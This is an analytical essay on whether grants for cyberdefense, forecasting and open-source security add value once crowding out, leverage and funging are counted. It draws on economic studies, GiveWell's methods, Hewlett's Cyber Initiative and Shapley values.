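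Varian's result is good evidence that shared software will receive too little money, but it also implies that a small grant can add no security. In his model, each party cuts its own effort by as much as others add. The same crowding out stopped the foundation's $3 million from buying any extra bug-hunting at the cloud company. If a donor gives $1 million towards the protections in the example above, the company lowers its own spending from $1.24 million to $0.24 million. Everyone is as exposed as before, even though an extra dollar of total spending would have prevented $10 of losses. If the donor instead gives the full $6.07 million, the company spends nothing, and about 80 percent of the grant adds to total spending.

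A donation doesn't crowd out other spending when nobody else would have spent anything. In the example, a company with less than $2 million at stake does best by spending nothing on extra security, because even its first dollar would save it less than a dollar. Suppose that 1,000 small organisations depend on the same piece of software, and each would lose $1 million if someone broke into it. None of them pays to improve the software, but together they stand to lose $1 billion, and the best level of spending for the group is about $21 million. A donor who contributes the first million displaces no other spending, at least as long as no large company uses the software too.

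So the argument from outside losses is strongest where many people would each lose a little. It is weaker where one rich user already pays for most of the work, even if that user pays far too little. The argument also doesn't apply to every shared system. Varian also considered systems that are only as reliable as their least careful user. If the users are identical, they choose the best level of effort on their own, so there is no shortfall for a donor to make up.

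### Forecasts with few buyers

80,000 Hours makes a similar argument about forecasting in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a September 2025 guide to AI tools that help people understand the world and coordinate with each other. The guide accepts that commercial incentives probably reduce the counterfactual impact of work on these tools, and suggests looking for gaps in the market. Companies might build advanced forecasting systems for financial trading anyway, but they face much less commercial pressure to build systems that predict other things well.

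The same reasoning applies to forecasting as to shared software. A public forecast that a famine is likely next spring could help aid agencies, farmers and several governments, all of whom can use it without paying whoever produced it. A trading firm might make the same forecast and keep it secret, because it is profitable only while others don't have it. The public may therefore gain very little from a forecast that a company has already paid for.

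A foreign ministry may pay for forecasts of political crises itself, which would narrow the funding gap. A defender of forecasting grants has to show that the ministry won't pay for them, or that its forecasts will stay secret or serve only its own interests.

The other is that companies don't sell forecasting separately. They build general-purpose AI models to write code and answer questions, and those models may become good at predicting elections and wars as a by-product. 80,000 Hours expects frontier models to eventually excel at tasks like these. If so, the market will supply the basic ability even though few customers asked for it. Donors would be left to fund collecting questions that matter to public decisions, scoring the answers, and getting officials to use them.

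80,000 Hours recommends this path only sometimes, and says readers may do more good working on one of its top-priority problems. It would like perhaps a few hundred more people to work on such tools. The guide therefore supports the claim that some gaps exist more strongly than the claim that forecasting in general deserves a large share of safety philanthropy.

### Which money counts

People disagree about neglectedness partly because some count all the money that goes towards a problem, while others count only what donors give.

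People who want to prevent nuclear war have had the same debate. Governments spend heavily on nuclear security. The American budget for nuclear weapons alone is tens of billions of dollars a year, some of it for controlling the weapons and detecting attacks. Donors give tens of millions, or perhaps somewhat more than a hundred million on a generous count, and the MacArthur Foundation, which was the largest donor, has left the field.

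Those who count only donors' money point out that some work can't come from a government. A defence ministry is unlikely to pay outsiders to lobby against its plans or publish an independent critique of its strategy. If such criticism changes how the ministry uses its budget, a bigger budget makes the criticism more valuable. On this view, heavy state spending shouldn't deter donors and may even be a reason for them to fund this work.

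Those who count spending from every source reply that returns should diminish as the total grows, whoever supplies the money. If a project were such a good use of money, a government would probably have funded it already, and a government that hasn't may have a good reason that outsiders can't see. MacArthur's departure shows how hard it is to interpret a funding gap. A donor thinking of replacing the foundation would want to know why it left, but observers disagreed. Some thought it left because its grants had achieved too little. Others replied that the disappointing evaluation covered only its work on weapons-grade material, and that it left because its priorities had changed.

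Neither way of counting works for every project, and a little algebra shows why. Let D be the money from donors, G the money from everyone else, and q the share of G that buys the same work a donor's grant would buy. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar is worth

w/(D + qG)

where w is the importance of the problem. Counting only donors' money amounts to setting q at 0, and counting all money sets it at 1. For lobbying a ministry, q may well be close to 0. For satellites that detect missile launches, it is close to 1. Most projects fall somewhere between.

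Even a very small q can matter when G is large. Suppose donors give $50 million a year to prevent nuclear war and governments spend $4 billion. If q is 1 percent, meaning that 1 percent of the government money buys the same kind of work, the total for that work is $90 million, and the next dollar is worth a little over half of what we would estimate from the donors' spending alone. If q is 10 percent, the total is $450 million, and the next dollar is worth a ninth of that estimate.

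In cyberdefense, G is about sixty times larger than in that example. If donors gave $20 million a year to the field, and only one dollar in a thousand of the world's security spending bought the same work, that would still be $247.5 million, about twelve times what the donors gave. Anyone who ignores commercial and government money in cyberdefense therefore has to believe that well under a thousandth of it pays for work like the donor's. That is hard to believe for an intrusion detector, but believable for a project that no company could sell and no agency would want, such as an independent test that might embarrass the makers of popular security products.

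### Drawing the boundary

*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (Linsefors and Amber Dawn, 2023) states the general point in its title. For example, the world may spend heavily on deterring nuclear war but almost nothing on preparing to feed people after one.

In the earlier example, cyberdefense was 100 times as important as alignment research and received 500 times as much money, so the next dollar there did one fifth as much good as the next dollar in alignment. A slice of cyberdefense with 2 percent of the field's importance would be twice as important as alignment research. If that slice received half as much money as alignment, the next dollar there would be worth 2w/(R/2), which is four times the w/R that the next dollar in alignment is worth.

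A donor who stopped at the average for cyberdefense would have missed an opportunity four times as good as alignment.

Objectors answer that a funder can get any result by choosing which slice of the field to count. This slice receives only 0.1 percent of all cyberdefense spending, which is half as much as alignment receives. Suppose a sceptic decides that some commercial products do the same job, so that the right figure is 1 percent. The slice then receives five times as much as alignment, and its next dollar does two fifths as much good as alignment's. Reclassifying less than a hundredth of the field's money has cut the estimated value of that dollar to a tenth of what it was, and no budget document shows where the slice's boundary should be.

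The formula also overestimates the value of funding slices that receive almost no money, because its estimate for the next dollar grows without limit as spending approaches zero. *A cause can be too neglected* describes some of the practical problems. The first people to work on a problem have no earlier research to build on, probably have to start a new organisation staffed by beginners, and must persuade others to care about something they have never heard of. So the first million dollars spent on an empty slice may achieve less than the tenth million.

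Some gaps in security spending exist for good reasons. In the second of Gordon and Loeb's two families of breach function, the best level of spending on an extremely vulnerable system is zero, because protecting it would cost too much for the little it achieved. A survey of security budgets would show these systems as neglected, but a donor shouldn't fund their protection either unless a breach would also hurt many outsiders.

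People can also be mistaken about which parts of a field are neglected. Natural solutions such as protecting rainforests are among the best-funded parts of climate philanthropy, though they may look neglected.

Looking at slices of a field can still be useful, because a grantmaker has to fund something narrower than "cyberdefense" and the field's average is a poor guide to any one project. But funders should run a few checks on a claim that some slice is neglected before they give money because of it.

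1. Define the slice by the harm it would prevent, before looking up the spending. "Attacks that stop small hospitals from treating patients" is a better definition than "open-source machine learning tools for small hospitals funded by charities", which excludes most of the competing money in advance.
2. Count everything that reduces that harm, including commercial products, and add money that could easily move in. If a company could adapt its bank software for hospitals in six months, the slice is less empty than it looks.
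3. Explain who would lose from the harm and why they don't already pay to prevent it. "A thousand clinics would each lose a little" is a good explanation. "Nobody has thought of it" needs more evidence.
4. Make the slice somewhat wider and somewhat narrower, and see whether it still beats the alternative. If a small change reverses the ranking, the ranking came from the boundary.
5. Divide the alternative just as finely. It is unfair to compare the best slice of cyberdefense with the average for alignment, which has underfunded parts of its own. A part of alignment with 20 percent of its importance and 5 percent of its money would also do four times as much good per dollar as alignment on average.

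The proposal to detect intruders on hospital networks does badly on the second check if its main users would be large hospitals that already buy such products. A free version for clinics that can't afford any product would do better, as long as they have someone to install it and respond to its alarms. If they don't, a better detector won't help them much, and the donor should probably consider paying for the staff.

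## The case for bringing other people's money forward or drawing it in

A health ministry may eventually pay for the security staff that small clinics need, or an insurer may pay to reduce what it spends on ransoms. A donor who expects this can still make a difference by changing when the money arrives, how much there is or what it buys. Anyone who defends a grant this way has to show that a small sum can change what a much larger funder does.

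### What a few months are worth

The argument about timing comes from Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which lists forecasting and information security tools among the applications worth speeding up. Forethought argues that AI is creating opportunities faster than investors and engineers can take them up, so a donor could bring some applications forward. It guesses that a donor could speed up the most obviously profitable ones by only weeks or months, and those with weaker commercial incentives by many months or even years.

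It gives two reasons why a small speed-up could matter. AI is improving so quickly that a tool a few months behind may be far less capable than it could be. A small speed-up could also change which of two capabilities arrives first, so that defenders can repair a weakness before attackers can exploit it. Forethought's appendices describe how market forces can cancel a grant's effect, but add that a speed-up can be worth funding even if it soon disappears, provided that it "arrives at a crucial time".

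Suppose that in January attackers get a new tool for breaking into hospital networks, and that without a grant hospitals would have a working defence in July. A grant brings the defence forward to April, so hospitals are exposed for three months instead of six. If each month of exposure carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, the grant cuts the total chance from about 5.9 percent to 3.0 percent. By August the hospitals are no better defended than they would have been without the grant, but they have still avoided three months of exposure.

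If attackers instead do all their damage in the first week, getting the defence three months sooner prevents no damage, because hospitals are still unprotected in January. The grant then helps only if it makes the defence arrive before the attack tool. If the defence could arrive at any time from a year before the tool to a year after it, with every date equally likely, a gain of three months has a one in eight chance of doing this. If the range is five years in each direction, the chance is one in forty.

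So the donor needs reason to expect the danger to fall within the months gained. The hospitals also have to install the defence in that time, and a tool that is ready in April protects nobody while it waits for next year's budget. Budget timing can also work in the donor's favour. A successful trial that finishes just before a ministry settles its annual spending might bring public money forward by a year, but if it finished a month later it might not bring the money forward at all.

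The speed-up must also help defenders more than attackers, which isn't guaranteed for a program that finds flaws in software. Forethought has a related worry that developing some applications sooner might speed up AI in general, which it treats as a downside to weigh against the benefit.

A head start can also last for a while if early users help improve later versions. If each new version keeps 80 percent of the previous one's head start, a gain of three months is still worth about a month and a half after three more versions. This is useful to a donor who expects a crisis but doesn't know when it will come.

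All this is plausible, but Forethought offers no measured case of a donor bringing an application forward. Its recommendation that perhaps 30 percent of people working on existential risk should focus on such applications today is therefore weakly supported. The argument also doesn't favour cyberdefense or forecasting in particular, because automated alignment research is on the same list and speeding it up by a few months could matter just as much.

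### Four ways a grant could draw in money

A funder can draw in other people's money by proving that a method works. A bank may refuse to buy a system that repairs software automatically if it doubts that the system is safe. If a foundation pays for a trial and the system works, the bank may buy it and its competitors may follow. Forethought has this in mind when it suggests demonstrating an application's value to change everyone else's incentives. But a trial only removes doubt, so it won't help if buyers already believe in the product but can't afford it, or if they would gain too little from it to pay.

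**Setting a benchmark or a prize.** Developers can train AI systems against a good benchmark, and they also compete to score well on it. Forethought suggests that a prize for better benchmarks might do more than paying directly for data. This seems promising for forecasting, where AI companies are already building general-purpose models at their own expense. A public set of questions about famines and military crises could steer some of that effort towards subjects that traders ignore. But companies might get better at answering the questions without producing anything an aid agency can use. Entrants also spend their own time and money competing for prizes, as they have for DARPA's, but some may be moving staff from other security work.

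**Training people whom agencies then hire.** A foundation might pay for two years of someone's education, and a government might then pay that person's salary for thirty. The whole salary doesn't count as money the foundation drew in, because the agency would probably have hired somebody anyway. The foundation adds the difference between the trainee's work and the work of whoever would have been hired instead, or all of the trainee's work if the post would have stayed empty. Governments also pay for some training. *A Proposed Cyber Initiative*, a 2014 memo by Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer to the board of the Hewlett Foundation, noted that the National Security Agency was funding selected universities to train experts it could later hire.

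A donor can offer matching funds, for example by promising $1 million for hospital security if hospitals put up another $1 million. If the hospitals had already budgeted that amount, the donor has added only its own $1 million. The hospitals also have to believe that the donor will withhold its money if they don't contribute, because otherwise they have no reason to find their share.

### What economists have measured

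Most research on crowding out is about what happens to private donations when a government gives money to a charity. In the classic theory, which Warr (1982) and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) helped develop, donors care how much the charity has to spend, not where the money comes from. So if the government taxed one of a food bank's donors an extra $30 and gave the money to the food bank, that donor would give $30 less.

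This complete offset, like the cloud company's, depends on strong assumptions. The donor has to know about the grant, regard the tax as a perfect substitute for the gift, and already have been giving at least $30. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, explains that the hypothesis of a complete offset quickly becomes hard to defend once the theory is more realistic. People who enjoy giving, for example, won't cut their gifts by the full amount.

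Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, tested the theory on the tax returns of 8,062 American charities that provided social services between 1985 and 2002. Because an event such as a hurricane increases both grants and donations, they used the seniority of each state's members of Congress to predict changes in grants that had nothing to do with need. They also estimated how much each dollar of fundraising brought in, to tell whether donors were withdrawing or charities had stopped asking.

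| Effect of an extra $1,000 in government grants | Change |
|---|---|
| Charity's spending on fundraising | −$141 |
| Donations lost because the charity raises funds less actively | −$798 |
| Change in donors' own willingness to give | +$41 |
| Total donations | −$757 |
| Money available for the charity's work, including the grant | +$384 |

Donations to the charities fell by about three quarters of the grant, mainly because the charities cut back on fundraising. Donors barely reacted to the grant itself. The charities cut back even though each dollar they spent on fundraising brought in more than five dollars.

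The exact figure is not very reliable. The paper gives the fall in donations as $727 in its introduction and $757 in its results. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 18 to 134 percent of the grant. Seniority in Congress is also a fairly weak predictor of grants, though Andreoni and Payne used a statistical method that handles weak predictors better. Their data show crowding out only with the correction for need, and the corrected estimate is 55 percent if they leave out crime-related charities and 126 percent if they add environmental ones.

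Heutel (2012), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, also used charities' tax returns but found that government grants attracted private donations, especially to younger charities. That fits the idea that donors treat a grant as a sign of quality when they know little about an organisation. De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues (2018), in *Do Government Expenditures Shift Private Philanthropic Donations to Particular Fields of Welfare?*, compared countries and found no link between public spending in a field and how much people gave to it. IZA World of Labor's review, *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, concludes that the evidence is mixed and that most studies find small or incomplete crowding out, or even some crowding in.

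The practical lesson from Andreoni and Payne may be more useful than their estimate. If charities lose donations because they stop asking for them, a funder, such as a foundation that supports a security nonprofit, can make continued fundraising a condition of the grant.

### When governments pay for research

Cyberdefense is more like military research than a food bank, and the evidence for crowding in is stronger for military research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) covers research and development (R&D) in 26 industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years. It also follows more than 12,000 French firms, using surveys from 1980 to 2015.

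Governments may subsidise an industry because it is thriving or because it is struggling, so a correlation between public funding and companies' own spending wouldn't show what the subsidy did. Moretti and colleagues instead used changes in a country's total defence research spending that followed wars, elections and terrorist attacks, which have little to do with any one industry's prospects. Because aerospace always receives a large share of that money and textiles a small one, they could predict how much each industry's public funding would change and see whether companies' own spending followed.

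In their preferred estimate, a 10 percent increase in public R&D led companies in the same industry and country to raise their own R&D by about 5.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 1.2 to 9.2 percent). For American aerospace in 2002, they calculated that $3.0 billion of defence R&D brought in $1.9 billion of private R&D, or 64 cents per public dollar.

Another possible explanation is that, after the attacks of September 2001, aircraft makers would have spent more on research even without subsidies because they expected more orders. Moretti and colleagues found that military purchases and wages, excluding R&D, didn't predict private research in the same way. This makes the explanation less likely, though they couldn't rule it out. They also caution that they didn't compare defence research with other kinds of public research.

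They suggest three ways public money might attract private money. It can pay for a laboratory that a company then uses for its own projects, produce knowledge that other companies build on, or help firms that can't borrow. A foundation's grant could work in the same ways if the obstacle is small enough for the grant to remove. A few million dollars might pay for a shared collection of malicious programs, but not for an aerospace laboratory.

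Public money can also fail to increase the total amount of research. If a country has a fixed number of specialised engineers, a government that hires more of them leaves fewer for companies. This could happen in AI security too, if a foundation pays a capable team to leave one useful project for another.

For a safety donor, the finding may even strengthen the case against giving. If companies respond to public research by doing more of their own, a bigger military cyber budget also leads to more private research, which makes the field more crowded than the budget alone would.

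### Whether donors move public budgets

All these estimates describe what private donors or companies do when a government spends more. A safety donor mostly needs to know what governments and companies do when a foundation spends more. Applying the estimates in reverse gives absurd answers. Suppose donors gave $20 million a year to cyberdefense and then added $2 million, a 10 percent increase. If the result for public R&D applied, the world's other security spending of $247.5 billion would rise by nearly $13 billion.

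Few studies test whether private donations to a charity change the government grants it receives, which is the question that matters here. Heutel is an exception. In his working paper, the estimates pointed towards crowding out but were not statistically significant. In the 2012 version, he reported no evidence of an effect either way. A small effect could still exist, but a donor can't cite this research as evidence that private gifts attract public money.

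Werfel (2018), in *Does charitable giving crowd out support for government spending?*, found in survey experiments that people randomly assigned to read about charitable giving in some area became less willing to support taxes and government spending for it. The effect came mainly from liberals for the arts, and from moderates and conservatives for human services. This shows how a donor's publicity could backfire. An official who reads that a foundation is protecting small hospitals might conclude that the ministry doesn't need to. However, the experiments measured survey answers rather than budget decisions, and few voters will ever hear about a grant for malware detection.

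### The Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative

One large foundation, Hewlett, tried for ten years to draw others into cybersecurity. In March 2014 Garcia and colleagues asked its board for $4 million a year for five years. They knew how much governments were spending, and their memo mentions a reported $23 billion for the Department of Defense's cyber activities from 2014 to 2019. But they thought that governments were concentrating on weapons and systems while companies defended their own networks, and that hardly anybody was working on long-term policy. Hewlett therefore wanted to build a field of independent experts who understood both the technology and the politics, rather than pay for better security products.

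In the memo, Garcia and colleagues made clear that Hewlett couldn't do this alone. Attracting new funders was one of their four goals, and they planned to show hesitant foundations that modest grants could make a difference. They also hoped that within five years government and industry would start paying for organisations Hewlett had supported. They listed other funders staying away among the main risks.

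Hewlett ended up spending far more than the original five-year request. According to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which the foundation commissioned from the consulting firm, the total came to $163.6 million over ten years, including 344 grants worth $157 million. The initiative opened with $15 million each for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, which together was more than twice the original request.

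Other donors did appear. Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats* mentions a $15 million gift from Robert and Renee Belfer for a cybersecurity project at Harvard, but describes Hewlett as still the only big foundation working on the issue. Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Craigslist founder's philanthropic organisation, pledged $50 million to "cyber civil defense" in 2022. Hewlett's programme director welcomed the money, but that doesn't show that Hewlett caused the pledge.

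SC Media's *Cyber nonprofits ask billionaire philanthropists to show them some love* reported that cybersecurity also climbed from 17th to 11th between 2015 and 2018 in an index of the causes funders support. Hewlett was making large grants in those years, so its money may account for much of the rise. The leaders of two cyber nonprofits told SC Media that everyone was competing for the same limited funds.

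Informing Change reviewed documents and survey data and interviewed foundation staff, consultants, other funders and a sample of grantees. It found that the field had grown and become better connected, with more students in cyber programmes and more journalists who understood the subject. Many interviewees expected the university programmes to survive without Hewlett. These achievements may justify the grants even if they attracted no other funding. But demand for graduates with expertise in cyber policy was still low, which is a problem for a strategy of training people and expecting others to employ them.

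The evaluation is much less encouraging about attracting funders. Its executive summary gives no figure for money that others contributed because of Hewlett. Some interviewees thought that other foundations would have been more likely to join if Hewlett had approached them early as partners, and suspected that its large first grants had deterred others by making further help look unnecessary. The evaluation also defends the decision to go first, because few foundations will take financial risks on work whose results are uncertain and hard to measure. Both views could be right, since a near-sole funder may be necessary to start a field and may then find it difficult to stop being the sole funder.

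Nobody knows how the field would have developed without the initiative. Major cyberattacks and the growth of the internet would have drawn attention to cyber policy anyway, and many of the people who praised Hewlett had received its money. In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the Hewlett Foundation considers whether it created a wave of interest or rode one, and answers "we did both." It calls the initiative indispensable to the field but admits that this is harder to prove. The answer is fair, but it doesn't tell a donor how much of the growth Hewlett's money caused.

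When the initiative closed at the end of 2023, Informing Change couldn't say whether the think tanks and other nonprofits outside universities had enough money to last. If Hewlett had drawn in lasting support for them, it should have been easiest to see at that point.

Governments have since put some money into a neighbouring area. The Internet Society Foundation (2026) distributes the Common Good Cyber Fund, which pools contributions from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom with money from Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Internet Society. The fund supports nonprofits that protect civil society and the internet's core infrastructure. Some of Hewlett's critics had wanted this kind of joint funding from the start, although the announcement does not connect it to Hewlett. The fund is also small. Its June 2026 call offered at least $3.5 million in about 15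 two-year grants, which works out at roughly a ninth of what Hewlett had spent in an average year.

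## How to estimate what a grant adds

Two people can agree about the size of a field, the quality of a team and the danger of an attack, and still disagree about whether to fund the team. Usually this is because they have different views of what would happen without the grant. Nobody can observe that, so the grantmaker has to guess. Writing the guess as a set of numbers at least lets critics identify which ones they think are wrong.

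Charity evaluators have the same problem, because governments and aid agencies often fund the programmes that evaluators recommend. GiveWell directs donations to health programmes in poor countries, and its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains how it deals with this. The same method can be used for software and forecasting, but with different numbers.

### Leverage and funging

GiveWell adjusts the value of each grant for crowding in, which it calls *leverage*, and for crowding out, which it calls *funging* (from "fungibility").

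To show how leverage works, GiveWell imagines a charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills. The purchase causes a government to spend another $5,000 handing them out, and the pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. GiveWell has used three different ways of working out the cost of saving a life in such a case:

| Method | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
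|---|---|---|---|
| Count everybody's spending (2011) | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Count half of the government's spending, because its alternative was half as effective (2014–2016) | $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's spending, and subtract the lives the government would have saved anyway (since 2017) | $5,000 | 750 | $6.67 |

The current method is the right one for a donor, who wants to know what changes in the world because of its own $5,000.

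Funging works the other way. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) compares the same malaria programme in two places. In Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, its researchers saw a 20 percent chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay if GiveWell didn't. In Togo they put the chance at 65 percent. They valued displaced money from one of those funders, the Global Fund, at about 14 percent of the value of the malaria programme, so displacement destroys about 86 percent of a grant's value. If that figure holds for both funders, the expected loss is

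- 0.20 × 0.86, or about 17 percent, in Sokoto
- 0.65 × 0.86, or about 56 percent, in Togo

GiveWell estimated that a dollar spent in Sokoto did about 30 times as much good as a cash transfer, and a dollar spent in Togo about 11 times as much. By the same rough arithmetic, the figures would be about 36 and 25 if the money displaced no other funding. Most of the difference between the two places therefore comes from a guess about two other funders.

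A reader asked where such probabilities came from and why GiveWell had chosen 20 percent rather than 5 or 80. A staff member replied that the probabilities were "necessarily subjective guesses" and that GiveWell picks a single number because it has to make a decision.

### From scenarios to a number

A grantmaker can apply the same method to one proposal:

1. Describe the work precisely, including when it would happen.
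2. List what other funders might do without the grant. The scenarios shouldn't overlap, and they should include somebody paying later or paying for only part of the work.
3. Give each scenario a probability, so that they add up to 100 percent.
4. For each scenario, value the work that happens only because of the grant, or happens sooner.
5. Add the value of whatever other funders do with the money the grant frees up.
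6. Multiply each value by its probability and add up the results.
7. Estimate separately how much new money the grant might draw in, and subtract what that money would have achieved elsewhere.

Suppose a foundation is considering a $5 million grant to a team that would find and patch flaws in widely used open-source software. Let 1 be the value of a dollar spent on patching that nobody else would ever have funded. The numbers here are hypothetical.

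| What happens without the grant | Probability | Value per dollar of the grant | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else pays | 40% | 1 | 0.400 |
| A company pays a year later | 35% | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| Somebody else pays now | 25% | 0.2 | 0.050 |
| Expected value | | | 0.625 |

If a company would have paid for the patches a year later, the grant makes the software safer for that year and lets the company spend its money on something else. The 0.5 covers both benefits. If another funder would have paid now, the patches would have arrived on time without the grant, and the only gain is what that funder does with the money it saves, which is worth 0.2 per dollar.

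The $5 million is therefore worth about $3.1 million of patching that nobody else would have funded. There is a 75 percent chance that the patches would come late or never without the grant, but that figure alone overstates the grant's value because a late patch is still worth something.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the grant draws in $20 million from companies that see the patches work. Their money is worth 1 per dollar here and would have been worth 0.3 in its former use, so the gain is 0.7 per dollar:

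10% × $20 million × (1 − 0.3) = $1.4 million

The total is about $4.5 million, or 0.9 per dollar of the grant.

The 10 percent has to be a difference between two probabilities. If the $20 million has a 15 percent chance of arriving with the grant and a 5 percent chance without it, the grant adds 10 percentage points. A grantmaker who enters 15 percent wrongly credits the grant with the 5 percent chance that companies would have come anyway. The grantmaker can make the same mistake by counting the company that would have paid next year among those the grant draws in.

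The 0.9 is also measured in dollars of patching. Before anyone can use it to choose between this grant and one for alignment research, somebody has to estimate what the alignment grant would add and put both in the same units.

### Which guess matters most

Here is how the estimate of 0.9 changes when one guess changes and the others stay the same. When the chance that nobody else pays changes, the chances of the other two scenarios stay in the same ratio.

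| Guess | Starting value | Range tried | Resulting value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody else pays | 40% | 20% to 60% | 0.78 to 1.03 |
| Value if a company would have paid a year later | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.82 to 0.99 |
| Value if somebody else would have paid now | 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.86 to 0.98 |
| Chance of drawing in new money | 10% | 0% to 30% | 0.63 to 1.47 |
| Amount drawn in | $20 million | $5 million to $40 million | 0.70 to 1.19 |
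| Value of that money in its former use | 0.3 | 0.9 to 0 | 0.67 to 1.03 |

The chance of drawing in new money matters most, since each extra percentage point adds $140,000 to the grant's value, while moving a percentage point from "somebody else pays now" to "nobody else pays" adds only $40,000. The funging half of the estimate is also capped at $5 million of patching, which is what the grant buys if nobody else would ever have paid. Leverage has no cap, because it grows with the size of the company the grantmaker imagines.

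The guess about whether a grant will attract other funders affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it, because economists have barely studied whether private grants move larger budgets. An advocate can therefore justify almost any grant by raising one probability that nobody can check. In this example, a 14 percent chance of drawing in $20 million is enough to push the value above 1. It would be sensible to report the two parts separately, as 0.6 from the patching itself and 0.3 from the chance of attracting other funders. If the grant is worth making only with the extra 0.3, the foundation is betting on crowding in and should examine that bet closely.

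The errors can also compound. The grant is worth about 0.3 per dollar if every guess in the table is at its unfavourable end, and about 3.3 if every guess is at its favourable end. Those extremes are unlikely, but the range is too wide for a second decimal place to be meaningful.

Even in a well-studied field, these guesses strongly affect the estimate. In GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024), the adjustment for funging in Burkina Faso cuts the programme's value by 43 percent, with a range from 23 to 64 percent. Across that range, the result falls from 24 times the value of cash transfers to 11 times. Only the death rate from malaria changes the result more. The effectiveness of the medicine, which has been tested in randomised trials, changes it much less.

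One possibility is missing from the patching example. A grant this year may lead companies to expect another next year and to drop their own plans, as some of Hewlett's critics suspected had happened in cyber policy. GiveWell left such long-term effects out of its 2018 model and considered them qualitatively, because they were too difficult to model. They are still worth a line in the estimate. A 10 percent chance that a company cancels $3 million of future patching, and spends the money on something worth 0.2 per dollar, would cost

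10% × $3 million × (1 − 0.2) = $240,000

That is small, but anyone who counts the money a grant might attract should also subtract the money it might keep others from giving.

The value of displaced money in its next use also deserves more attention than it usually gets. When American aid cuts left gaps in malaria programmes in 2025, GiveWell considered filling some of them. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps* explains that the grants might displace government money, which would then probably go to treating malaria instead of preventing it. GiveWell had no strong view about which use was better. If the two are about equally good, displacement takes away almost none of a grant's value. Similarly, a company that no longer has to patch one library might patch another that matters just as much, in which case the 0.2 in the example should be close to 1.

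### Two funders, one result

Suppose a foundation has to write the patches and a company has to install them. If either had stayed out, nothing would have happened, so each can truthfully claim the whole result. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that both claims are correct but that adding them together is a mistake. The foundation's impact is the difference between the actual world and one in which only the foundation is missing. To find the joint impact, one has to compare the actual world with one in which both are missing, which counts the result once.

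When a group of funders adds up its members' impact, double counting can make the total larger than the impact that actually occurred. It can also lead funders to choose worse projects. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example in which two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If each donor claims all 15 units from the shared project, it looks better to both than a separate project, even though the two separate projects would produce 20 units in total.

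The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total. Imagine the donors arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and give each donor the average of what its arrival adds. With two donors, A and B, and with v for the value a group can produce, A's share is

½ × v(A) + ½ × (v(A and B) − v(B))

Neither donor can produce anything alone on the shared project, so Alice gets ½ × 0 + ½ × (15 − 0) = 7.5, and so does Bob. Each would get 10 from a separate project. Donors who tried to maximize their Shapley credit would therefore choose the separate projects, which is the better outcome because they produce 20 in total rather than 15.

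The same formula applies when one funder draws in another. Suppose the favorable outcome in the patching example, which had a 10 percent chance, happens, and nobody else would have paid for the foundation's patches. The foundation's $5 million is worth 5 on its own, and the companies' $20 million would have been worth 6 in its former use. Together they are worth 25.

| | Counterfactual claim | Shapley share |
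|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 25 − 6 = 19 | ½ × 5 + ½ × 19 = 12 |
| Companies | 25 − 5 = 20 | ½ × 6 + ½ × 20 = 13 |
| Sum | 39 | 25 |

(All figures are in millions of dollars of patching. The companies' claim compares what they did with doing nothing at all.)

The Shapley value is a better way to divide credit, but that doesn't mean a grantmaker should use it to decide on a grant. In Alice's case, suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 towards the shared project and can't get it back. If Alice joins, her $1,000 adds 15 units, and if she goes elsewhere it adds 10. If she decided by her Shapley share of 7.5, she would go elsewhere, and the world would lose 5 units. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejects this kind of reasoning, which he calls the "share-of-the-total" view, and judges an act by the difference it makes compared with the alternatives.

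A defender of Shapley values can answer that Bob's payment is now fixed and only Alice is still deciding. That gives the right answer, but only because, as Sempere notes, the Shapley value for a single agent is just the counterfactual value. If Bob hasn't paid and will copy whatever Alice does, the world gets 15 units if she joins and 20 if she doesn't. An ordinary counterfactual comparison then favors staying out, provided she subtracts what Bob would otherwise have funded, as GiveWell does for other funders in its leverage adjustment. The donors would still go wrong only if each assumed that the other would join and neither asked, and asking is easier than calculating Shapley values.

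Shapley shares also depend on how one counts the participants. In Sempere's example, a charity reminds parents in an Indian state to have their children vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but for only about 45,000 if it counts as ten separate bodies that are all necessary, even though the same children are vaccinated. A foundation shouldn't have to decide whether a company counts as one participant or as several departments before it can evaluate a grant.

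### Finding out what would have happened

A grantmaker can base the probabilities on evidence, starting by asking applicants who else has turned them down and why. Several recent rejections suggest that nobody else will pay. But the other funders may have said no because they expected this foundation to say yes, or because the project is weak, in which case nobody should fund it. Applicants also have an incentive to mention their rejections and leave out a promising conversation with a cloud company. The grantmaker should therefore ask about pending applications too, and call the other funders.

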